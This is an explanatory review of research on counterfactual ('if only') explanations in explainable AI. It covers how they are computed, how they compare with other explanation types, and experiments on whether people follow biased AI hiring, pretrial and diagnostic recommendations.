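# Counterfactual Explanations and Biased AI Recommendations: How "If Only" Explanations Affect Human Decisions

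## What a counterfactual explanation says and how it is computed

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to an AI system would have had to differ for the system to give another result. An example is "If candidate B's education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, showed this explanation to people who were playing hiring managers with a biased AI assistant. Counterfactual explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable, and researchers have proposed them for credit, medicine, bail decisions and hiring. Researchers have only begun to test whether they make people more or less likely to follow biased advice.

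Taken literally, the sentence means only that the system's output would switch to B if B's education were higher and everything else about the two candidates stayed the same. It does not imply that better-educated people do the job better or that education weighed more than anything else, and it does not specify how much higher B's education would have to be. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose article *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* made this form of explanation popular, stress that such statements describe what a decision depends on and need not reflect reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Similarly, if a system scored applicants by star sign, a counterfactual explanation about an applicant's birthday could be true.

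### Searching for the nearest input

The 2017 article grew out of a dispute among scholars over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies did not want to disclose their models, so Wachter and colleagues proposed a kind of explanation that does not require disclosing the model. For example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. An income of a million pounds would presumably also have been enough, but knowing that would not help her. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the desired result, an idea they take from the philosophical concept of the "closest possible world".

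To find it, they minimise the following quantity over all possible alternative inputs x′:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f is the model and y′ is the desired result. Unlike training, this search adjusts the data and holds the model's internal weights fixed.

The left-hand part, the loss term, is the squared gap between the model's output for the altered input and the desired output. The right-hand part is the distance term, which grows as the altered input moves away from the actual one. The number λ sets how much weight the loss gets relative to the distance, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) state the same problem more simply in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

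Most of the difficulty hides in d. A year of employment and a pound of income have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how many pounds make a year. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features (the items of information the system uses) after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value in the data from the middle value:

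d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A counterfactual can then change a widely varying feature by a large amount and still count as close to the original case. Adding absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Their law-school example shows how much this choice can change the explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year marks from earlier grades, the score on the law-school entrance test (LSAT) and race, and then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student had to raise a grade-point average of 2.7 to 8.4, a grade nobody can get. With the weighted distance and the same network, that student could keep the 2.7 but needed an LSAT score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

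### A worked example

Suppose a hiring system computes a score as 3 × experience + 2 × education + references. Each feature takes whole values from 2 to 10, and the system recommends anyone who scores at least 40. A candidate with 6 for experience, 5 for education and 8 for references scores 18 + 10 + 8 = 36, four points short.

No single one-point increase is enough, since even a point of experience only brings the score to 39. Four different changes with a total size of two points do reach the threshold:

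| Change | New score | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes | Features changed | Weighted sum, if education's deviation is 2 and the others' is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education +2 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Experience +2 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Experience +1, education +1 | 41 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Experience +1, references +1 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

References alone cannot do it. Even a perfect 10 leaves the candidate at 38.

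The example also shows what λ does. For a pass mark, it makes sense to count only missing points as loss, so that a score of 42 carries no penalty. At λ = 0.1, raising experience by one gives the lowest total, 1.1, because the distance is 1 and the single missing point adds only 0.1. But the candidate then has 39 points and still fails. At λ = 2, the total for that change rises to 3, while raising education by two gives a total of 2, so the search selects the education change, which reaches the pass mark.

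Four terms describe what such a search produces.

A counterfactual explanation is *valid* if the stated change would alter the system's result. Here, "If your references had been 10" is invalid, while "If your education had been 10" is valid, though a much smaller change would be enough.

A counterfactual is *minimal* if it is valid and changes the input as little as possible. Which changes are minimal depends on how we measure them. By the plain sum, all four changes in the table are minimal. If we square the changes before adding them, only the two mixed ones are minimal, and by the weighted sum in the last column, only the education change is. We can also count the features that change, which *NICE* (2021) treats as another, rough kind of distance. The whole-number scale matters too. If fractions were possible, an extra 1⅓ points of experience would be enough and would have the smallest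 plain sum.

A counterfactual explanation is *actionable* if the person can make the change it describes. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, study this for scores that add up weighted features, like the one above. Their program searches only among changes that a person can make. Age and marital status stay as they are, and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. The program either returns the easiest change that works or proves that none exists. For a candidate who could improve only their references, it would prove that no possible change works.

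An *upward* counterfactual describes a better outcome than the actual one, such as being selected, and a *downward* counterfactual describes a worse one. The sentence about candidate B is upward. The distinction comes from psychology, and Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) brought it to AI explanations in *For Better or Worse*, using essentially the same optimisation.

### Someone chooses which shortfall to name

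The designer decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the rejected candidate hears about education or experience by picking a distance measure or a rule for breaking ties. The scoring formula does not settle the choice, because both answers are valid and, by the plain sum, equally close.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe two lenders. One lender's data might equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different explanations without either lying. Barocas and colleagues worry that this latitude gives decision-makers a new kind of power. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, describe a hypothetical market in which advertisers bid for space next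 to explanations. An employer in that market would have a reason to tell applicants that they lack Python skills if providers of Python courses pay well.

The nearest change also doesn't reliably match what people would choose for themselves. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd-workers pairs of ways to turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. The workers preferred the closer option in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence about ordinary cases, because the sample was tiny and the pairs were deliberately chosen so that two distance measures disagreed. The workers' comments are more informative. One ranked education as the hardest thing to change, while another ranked it in the middle, behind the loan amount and income, so no single set of weights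 can suit both.

The sentence about candidate B names only one feature. The obvious remedy is to give several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues already recommended a varied set, and Ustun and colleagues generate a list of alternative changes, which for the candidate above could contain all four rows of the table. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) goes further by looking for a broad set of minimal changes without fixing a cost function beforehand. However, Barocas and colleagues point out that an outsider with enough explanations can reconstruct the model, and that companies will resist this.

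### Comparing two candidates

It also differs from the loan example in that candidate B lost to candidate A rather than falling short of a fixed mark.

The system now compares two candidates and recommends the one with the higher score. Candidate B, from the worked example, has 36 points. Candidate A has 8 for experience, 4 for education and 6 for references, which gives a score of 38. B therefore needs 39 points, and one extra point for experience would bring B to that score. This is now the only minimal change, whereas four changes tied before. B's explanation depends partly on A's score, so it could differ against another rival even if nothing about B changed.

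Raising B's education by two would also reverse the result, so "if candidate B's education had been higher" is valid here, although B already has more education than A. A reader would naturally take the sentence to mean that B had less education than A. Lowering A's experience by one point would also reverse the result, because A would drop to 35 and B would win. That outcome is better for B and worse for A, so "upward" only makes sense in a pairwise choice if the explanation specifies which candidate it refers to.

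Kuhl and Bush designed every explanation to concern the candidate the assistant had not recommended and to name a feature on which that candidate scored lower than the rival. Their program chose the feature by comparing the two profiles and did not run the kind of search described above, so the procedure did not guarantee validity.

Counterfactual explanations of rankings can change other inputs as well. *Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) looks for skills that would move an expert up a list if added to the expert's own profile or to those of collaborators. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) explains why a recommender system ranks item T above item C. It keeps both items the same and lists entries in the user's history whose removal would put C ahead.

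### The person judged and the person judging

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for an explanation: to help the affected person understand the decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time. Most of the technical work since has served the last aim, called recourse. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, report that researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, many of them for this purpose.

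Upadhyay and colleagues distinguish people who are subject to a decision from workers who make one, such as a recruiter with an AI assistant. The recruiter cannot raise candidate B's education, so she uses the counterfactual as a reason to accept or discount the recommendation. She has to judge whether education should have decided the case and whether the call was close, and it hardly matters to her whether B could get another degree. In theory a counterfactual helps her judge closeness, because it shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examines whether counterfactuals help in practice, using state court judges who received counterfactual explanations of pretrial risk scores. Its title reflects an obvious objection, that the defendant in the hypothetical is not the one in court.

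The two readers may need different explanations from the same model. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the Flemish public employment service. To advise job seekers, it lists missing skills that would make a profile suitable if added. To explain why a system suggested a match, it lists skills already on the CV whose removal would cancel the suggestion.

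Evidence about one kind of reader is therefore a poor guide to the other. Kuhl and colleagues had 161 people play a game in which they chose plants to feed a colony of aliens, and told some of them after every second round which choice would have given a better result. These players did better than those who were told only about worse results or received no explanation. But they were choosing for themselves and had another round coming, and neither is true of a recruiter who reads about candidate B.

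### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the law generally prohibits discrimination. The law-school network took race as an input. In the published sample, the explanations for the three white students mentioned only the LSAT, while those for the two Black students also mentioned race, as in "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". Such an explanation is good evidence that the model treated the student differently because of race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that omits race does not show that race was irrelevant.

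Many systems that never receive the protected attribute still discriminate by using a proxy feature, one that looks neutral but is correlated with a protected attribute. Suppose the hiring system above measures experience in unbroken years of work, and women in the applicant pool have taken more career breaks. A woman with 6 for experience loses to a man with 8, and the explanation is that she would have won with more experience. This explanation is valid and may well be minimal, but it does not include gender. The recommendation is still biased, meaning that it depends on a protected attribute or a proxy for one, and the woman is the disadvantaged candidate.

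Proxies are hard to remove because they often also carry real information about merit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a correction for bias on two real datasets. The correction brought the groups' rates of favourable decisions closer together but did not make them equal, because the merit features were still correlated with the protected attributes. The paper leaves it to future work to identify which neutral-looking features leak information about those attributes.

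## How counterfactual explanations differ from other kinds, in content and in effect

The rejected candidate in the threshold example has 6 for experience, 5 for education and 8 for references, which gives a score of 36, four points short of the pass mark. A counterfactual is one way to explain this rejection. Developers also use similar past cases, general rules, and feature attributions, which show how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested all four on the same loan applications.

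### One rejection, four explanations

| Form | Explanation of this rejection | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 8 for experience instead of 6, the system would have recommended the candidate. | One change that is enough | Where the 36 points came from, and which other changes would work |
| Feature attribution | Compared with an average candidate: experience −3, education −4, references +1. | What pulled the score down, and by how much | The pass mark, and what it would take to reach it |
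| Similar past cases | Three earlier candidates each had one point more on a single feature. The system rejected all three. | Whether the system treated similar people alike | How much each feature counts |
| General rule | The system rejects everyone with at most 6 for experience and at most 5 for education. | A condition that guarantees rejection, for this candidate and for others | How close the candidate came |

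The attribution needs a point of comparison, because a feature can only lower a score relative to something. Here the comparison is an average candidate with 7 on every feature, who scores 21 + 14 + 7 = 42. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the candidate's distance from the average:

- experience: 3 × (6 − 7) = −3
- education: 2 × (5 − 7) = −4
- references: 1 × (8 − 7) = +1

The contributions add up to −6, exactly the gap between 42 and 36.

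Education lowered the score more than experience did, but the counterfactual in the table uses experience. Both explanations are correct. The attribution depends on how far the candidate is from the average, while the counterfactual depends on how easily the candidate could gain the four missing points, and each extra point for experience adds three to the score. A counterfactual can even include a strength. References already count in this candidate's favour, but one more point for references and one more for experience would also bring the score up to the pass mark.

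Attributions depend on whom the candidate is compared with as much as counterfactuals depend on the distance measure. If we compare the candidate with the rival from the pairwise example, who has 8 for experience, 4 for education and 6 for references, the contributions are −6, +2 and +2. Education, which was the candidate's greatest weakness compared with the average, is now an advantage.

One multiplication per feature is enough only if the score is a weighted sum of the features. For more complicated models, several of the experiments below used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output, switches the features to the candidate's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

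Suppose the hiring system also gave 4 bonus points to anyone with at least 7 for both experience and education. The average candidate would then have 46 points, and ours would still have 36. A drop in either feature removes the bonus, so whichever drops first also accounts for those 4 points. If experience drops first, it accounts for −7 and education for −4. If education drops first, it accounts for −8 and experience for −3. Averaged over both orders, experience accounts for −5 and education for −6, which together with +1 for references make up the 10-point gap. But a reader who sees only those three numbers cannot tell that there is a bonus.

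An explanation that uses similar past cases can show what the system decided about earlier candidates or what happened to them, such as whether they did well in the job. Only the outcomes let the reader notice that the system has been wrong about candidates like the current one. In hiring, these outcomes are often missing because employers rarely know how the people they rejected would have done.

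The rule in the table holds because even a candidate with perfect references would have only 38 points if the rule covered them. But a candidate the rule doesn't cover can also fail to be recommended, since one with 7, 5 and 8 has only 39 points. Cau and Spano displayed two numbers with each rule, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the cases covered by the rule in which it matches the system's decision, which is 100% here. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Features take whole values from 2 to 10, so this rule covers five of the nine values for experience and four of the nine for education. If every combination were equally common, the coverage would be 5/9 × 4/9, or about 25%.

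### What readers learn about the system

Researchers published many methods for generating counterfactuals before checking whether people understood the results. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users, and reports one of the first large comparisons.

The study's 127 participants learned to predict the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. In the first 40 cases, participants guessed and then saw the right answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation ("John is over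 the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any help.

Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right in 63.6% of cases, the causal group in 61.4% and the control group in 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, so the counterfactuals helped a little, but not demonstrably more than the causal sentences.

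The ratings differed more. Participants gave the counterfactuals 27.8 points for satisfaction and 26.2 for trust, and the causal explanations 22.8 and 20.2. The control group's ratings, 25.9 and 23.1, were not significantly lower than the counterfactual group's, so the difference may reflect annoyance with the causal explanations, which repeated a number already on the screen, rather than a liking for counterfactuals.

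A newer experiment found even less benefit. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI prediction. One group received no explanation. The other three received feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, or counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the ranges led to significantly better estimates than no explanation. The single-value counterfactuals narrowly missed significance, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish that ranges are better than single values. When participants later had to guess what the AI would predict for new houses, none of the explanations had helped.

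The sentence about candidate B gives the reader neither a value nor a range.

The format also affects how much people like counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues gave participants one short sentence about one feature. Cau and Spano showed participants three complete alternative loan applications with the changes highlighted, and the participants found these harder to understand than attributions. Sometimes a counterfactual differs from a causal explanation only in wording. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a smart-home study with 17 participants, the two were equivalent in substance in scenes involving conditions that nobody could change.

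### From the system's output to beliefs about the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) examined whether people mistake a counterfactual about an AI system for a fact about the world.

Participants imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system, using nine features, had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read a counterfactual for each feature, such as that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted at least £30,000. The other features included an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each feature to Tom as a way to raise his salary, and also rated how well it predicted high salaries.

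In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who had read counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But they did not rate the features as better predictors than did the group that had seen only the prediction. This matters because someone who learned only that a penthouse is a good sign of a high salary would have no reason to tell Tom to rent one. The effect was small, and it did not appear for the degree or for working in the public or private sector. Participants already believed that those affected pay, so their ratings had little room to rise.

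The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people, which also tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not causes. Their recommendations were lower and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen the prediction without an explanation.

The experiments do not show how much of this is due to the "if only" form. Tešić and Hahn did not test any other kind of explanation, and people who saw the counterfactuals also learned that each feature would raise the prediction, while the group without explanations knew only that the system used these features. An attribution such as "office plant: +£2,000" might have misled people just as much.

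### Following wrong advice

People who make decisions with an AI assistant need to know whether an explanation reduces overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature importance explanations. The paper's data support a reduction, but the 21% figure does not measure it.

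Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients moving a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and rated the quality of the movement. They first rated each video without the AI and could revise their rating after seeing the AI's. In one condition, the AI's rating came with only an attribution, a chart of the three most important features. In the other, it came with the same kind of chart plus a counterfactual in text. The AI was wrong about five of the eight videos in each condition.

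That makes 136 decisions per condition. With counterfactuals, participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions, which is 21% of 136. But a wrong decision can also consist of rejecting a correct AI rating, so the figure is a net gain in correct decisions. The counts that Lee and Chew report, divided by the number of decisions in which the AI was wrong or right, look like this:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
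|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer acceptances of wrong AI ratings | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Fewer acceptances of correct AI ratings | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

Overreliance fell by much more than 21%, but participants also followed the AI less when it was right. The therapists became almost as sceptical of correct ratings as of wrong ones. Given how often they followed each, adding counterfactuals would do harm if the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, and few people would use an AI less accurate than that. Average trust in the system also fell, from 74 to 45 on a 100-point scale.

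Another result in the same paper makes the benefit look smaller. Lee and Chew compared each group's performance before and after it saw the AI's wrong ratings. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 points with feature importance and by 2.8 with counterfactuals, and the laypeople's fell by 18.0 and 14.0. The gaps between the two explanation types, 5.8 and 4.0 points, are much smaller than those in the table. This suggests that the two conditions already differed somewhat before anyone saw an explanation, which could easily happen with 17 participants.

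Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, ran a much larger experiment on pretrial risk scores, using real data on defendants. Each of their 559 participants judged how likely 30 defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw the model's risk score. Four more groups saw the profile, the score and an explanation. Two of these groups got SHAP attributions, either the full list or only the strongest feature in each direction. The other two got three counterfactual profiles that would have switched the score from high risk to low or from low to high. These profiles could change any of the six features in one group but only three in the other.

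On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's accuracy was 0.80. People who saw its score without an explanation had an accuracy of 0.76, and the groups given explanations had accuracies between 0.74 and 0.76, so explanations did not improve decisions overall. But when the model's score was misleading, people who had seen the more varied counterfactuals did better than people who saw only the score. No other explanation had this effect.

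Participants' comments suggest how counterfactual explanations could affect decisions. One person lowered the risk rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped, which is a sensible use of a counterfactual. Another ignored the explanations because they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why."

The 2025 experiment by Cau and Spano weakly supports the same conclusion. They divided 288 people into six groups: one without AI, one with unexplained AI predictions and one for each of the four forms of explanation. Each person decided on eight loan applications, and the AI was wrong about three. No form of explanation met the researchers' strict standard for improved accuracy, although counterfactuals came closest.

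In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano reported that counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI when it was right, which is a little misleading. Their estimates imply almost no gain in accuracy in those cases, where agreeing with the AI is the same as being accurate. The improvement in accuracy seems to come from cases in which the AI was wrong. The baseline was the group without any AI, so this does not show that counterfactuals are better than attributions.

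People shown similar past cases saw nearly the same screen as the counterfactual group, but with three real applications that resembled the current one instead of three altered versions of it. The similar cases had no measurable effect.

Similar cases may help only if people also see the true answers. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Attributions increased overreliance. Two similar cases, shown with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced it. Participants could use these cases to form their own view, and when the AI had been wrong about one, they saw that it might be wrong again.

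Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, left out the true answers and found the opposite. Their 274 participants identified birds in photographs, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, participants kept their answer 89% of the time on average without an explanation, 84% with attributions, 79% with similar photographs and 73% with both. The missing answers plausibly explain why the results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, but bird photographs are also very different from income data, and thinking aloud may have made the participants in the earlier study more careful.

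Counterfactuals can also make people rely on AI more. At the end of the 2026 house-price experiment, participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen counterfactuals with ranges chose the AI's estimate more often than those who had seen no explanations. Single-value counterfactuals and importance scores made no significant difference, and the effect of the ranges disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this task, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But an explanation that increases reliance could also increase it when the AI is unreliable.

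### What this suggests about biased advice

In none of these experiments did the researchers deliberately make the AI biased, so they support only a forecast.

Counterfactuals seem to help most when the AI is wrong, but the people in those experiments had some way to notice the mistake. A therapist who disagrees with the AI can watch the patient's arm again. Biased hiring advice may not contain a visible mistake in any single case. If two candidates are about equally good, recommending the man is defensible. The problem shows only when the system does it every time, and an explanation about one candidate's education does not help anyone see that pattern.

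"If candidate B's education had been higher" also gives a reason that most managers already accept, so it can make the recommendation seem reasonable without their having to believe anything new. Tešić and Hahn found no significant change in beliefs about degrees because people were already convinced.

Other kinds of explanation can also hide a bias. If a system never receives gender as an input, neither an attribution nor a rule will list it. Similar past cases might reveal the bias if the display includes gender and the reader sees enough cases.

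Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to testing whether people notice unfairness. Their model did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race, and the researchers measured how much more often the model wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Only one of the five groups, the people who had seen full attributions, gave fairness ratings that tracked this gap, so the result may be due to chance. Even that group did not rely less on the model when it was less fair.

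Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points with the unexplained score and 0.59 with the varied counterfactuals. Some participants had expected the algorithm to be racist from the start, and one wrote of routinely reducing its scores for Black defendants. Counterfactuals may have prompted such people to act on a suspicion they already had. A manager who does not suspect the hiring system lacks that reason to object and is more likely to take the sentence about education at face value. The most plausible forecast is therefore that counterfactuals will have a small average effect on whether people accept biased advice, and that the direction of the effect will depend on whether they already distrust the system.

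## Résumé screening with biased recommendations and no explanation

To measure what an "if only" explanation adds, we need to know how people respond to biased recommendations without explanations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants in 1,526 rounds, with and without a racially biased AI.

### Three candidates out of five

In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate had a work history from a different occupation. Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose him, because that suggested they were not paying attention.

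All the candidates were men. Names such as Todd O'Brien or Jamal Washington signalled their race, as did memberships in student and heritage groups. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each of 16 occupations. Half the occupations were high-status, such as computer systems analyst, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

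A participant who picks three of the four qualified candidates has to take both members of one group and one of the other. The researchers therefore recorded how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates. Someone choosing at random among the four would do so 50% of the time.

The AI marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. Wilson and colleagues describe no explanations for these marks, although the instructions to participants mentioned that information about the AI's reasons might appear. All participants completed one round without AI, then three rounds in random order with a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased AI. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group, and the severely biased AI recommended only the two candidates from one group. To set the moderate bias, the researchers ranked the same résumés with three real language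 models, which mostly preferred white candidates. They then used the average size of that preference, in either the same or the opposite direction.

### How closely people followed the AI

The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates and how often participants chose more white candidates than others, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

| AI's recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
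|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | even | 48.8% | even | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI or with a neutral AI, participants treated the groups about equally. The evidence for this is stronger for the high-status jobs than for the low-status jobs, where the two figures are 12 points apart, although the difference is not statistically significant. The round without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have changed the later choices, but either should have changed choices in the neutral rounds too.

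Severe bias moved choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction for the high-status jobs. A figure of 90% means that participants chose both recommended candidates in nine rounds out of ten, not that 90% of the selected candidates were white, which the task made impossible. Each white candidate then had about a 95% chance of selection, and each of the others about 55%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a demographic parity ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean equal treatment and 0.5 was the lowest value the task allowed. With moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71.

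These participants lost little by following the AI, because the candidates were nearly interchangeable. The experiment does not show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice.

The no-explanation groups in Kuhl and Bush's experiment are a more direct comparison for the sentence about candidate B. Still, the résumé results suggest that an explanation could reduce acceptance of severely biased advice much more than it could increase it, because people already accepted such advice in 85 to 91% of rounds without one.

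Most of these participants were not recruiters, but hiring experience made no detectable difference to how well they resisted the biased recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Those with AI support were as likely to follow a system that favoured men and Germans as one that ignored gender and nationality, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the biased system could lead them to discriminate. These recommendations came with a weight for each feature, so the study does not measure the effect of unexplained advice.

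### The association test and people's opinion of the AI

Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after the screening task. The test measures how quickly people sort words and faces when two categories share a response key. Someone who sorts faster when "white" shares a key with words such as "competent" than with words such as "incapable" presumably associates white people with status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

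Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first can increase the selection of candidates who do not fit the stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. The preference for Asian candidates changed in low-status jobs instead, where it fell by 12.6%.

This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The order of the tasks changed how much participants favoured white candidates for high-status over low-status jobs, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant sign that the test's effect depended on what the AI recommended. The test may therefore have shifted people's own leanings without making them any more resistant to the AI. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025)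 suggests that companies could reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. The experiment makes this worth trying but does not establish that it would work.

People's test scores and stated beliefs about race and status did not predict their choices. Those who afterwards rated the AI's recommendations as important or good tended to follow them more. Even among people who called the recommendations poor, severe bias towards the other group made a white majority in high-status jobs 44.6% less likely than without AI.

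Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched the stereotype, with the AI favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status jobs. When the bias contradicted the stereotype, their choices changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one.

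That is plausible, but each participant saw only one direction of bias, so the two figures come from different people. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have called the AI unimportant because they had just disagreed with it. In that case, the rating would not explain why they disagreed. The safer conclusion is that an employer cannot rely on recruiters' own reports of how much an AI influences them.

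### After the AI is gone

The résumé experiment cannot show carry-over, a change in people's unaided decisions after they have worked with an AI, because the round without AI always came first. The earlier evidence for carry-over comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half it was negative.

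Some participants also saw the AI's diagnosis, without an explanation. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. "Bias" here means a systematic error and does not involve a protected attribute.

In the first experiment, which had 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a second phase. The table shows the share of misleading samples that participants got wrong.

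| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI and then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI and then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, alone and then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. Practising alone first did not protect people either. Participants in the last row did the task almost perfectly on their own, but made the same error as everyone else once they had the AI's recommendations.

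People may have learned a slightly wrong rule from the AI. This fits the results better than the idea that they had stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again, because they also tended to extend the AI's mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified for them. In Experiment 3, those who had started with the AI put 3.72 of five such samples in the category its error suggested, compared with 2.65 for those who had started alone. Many participants also said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, including 58% of the AI group in Experiment 2 and 81% of all participants in Experiment 3.

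Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found carry-over again with 243 new participants. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning got 24% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. A third group had used the AI after reading a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, the warning hardly helped (32% errors with it, 35% without). Afterwards, the warned group's error rate was 15%, which did not differ significantly from either other group's, so this experiment alone leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a clearer benefit.

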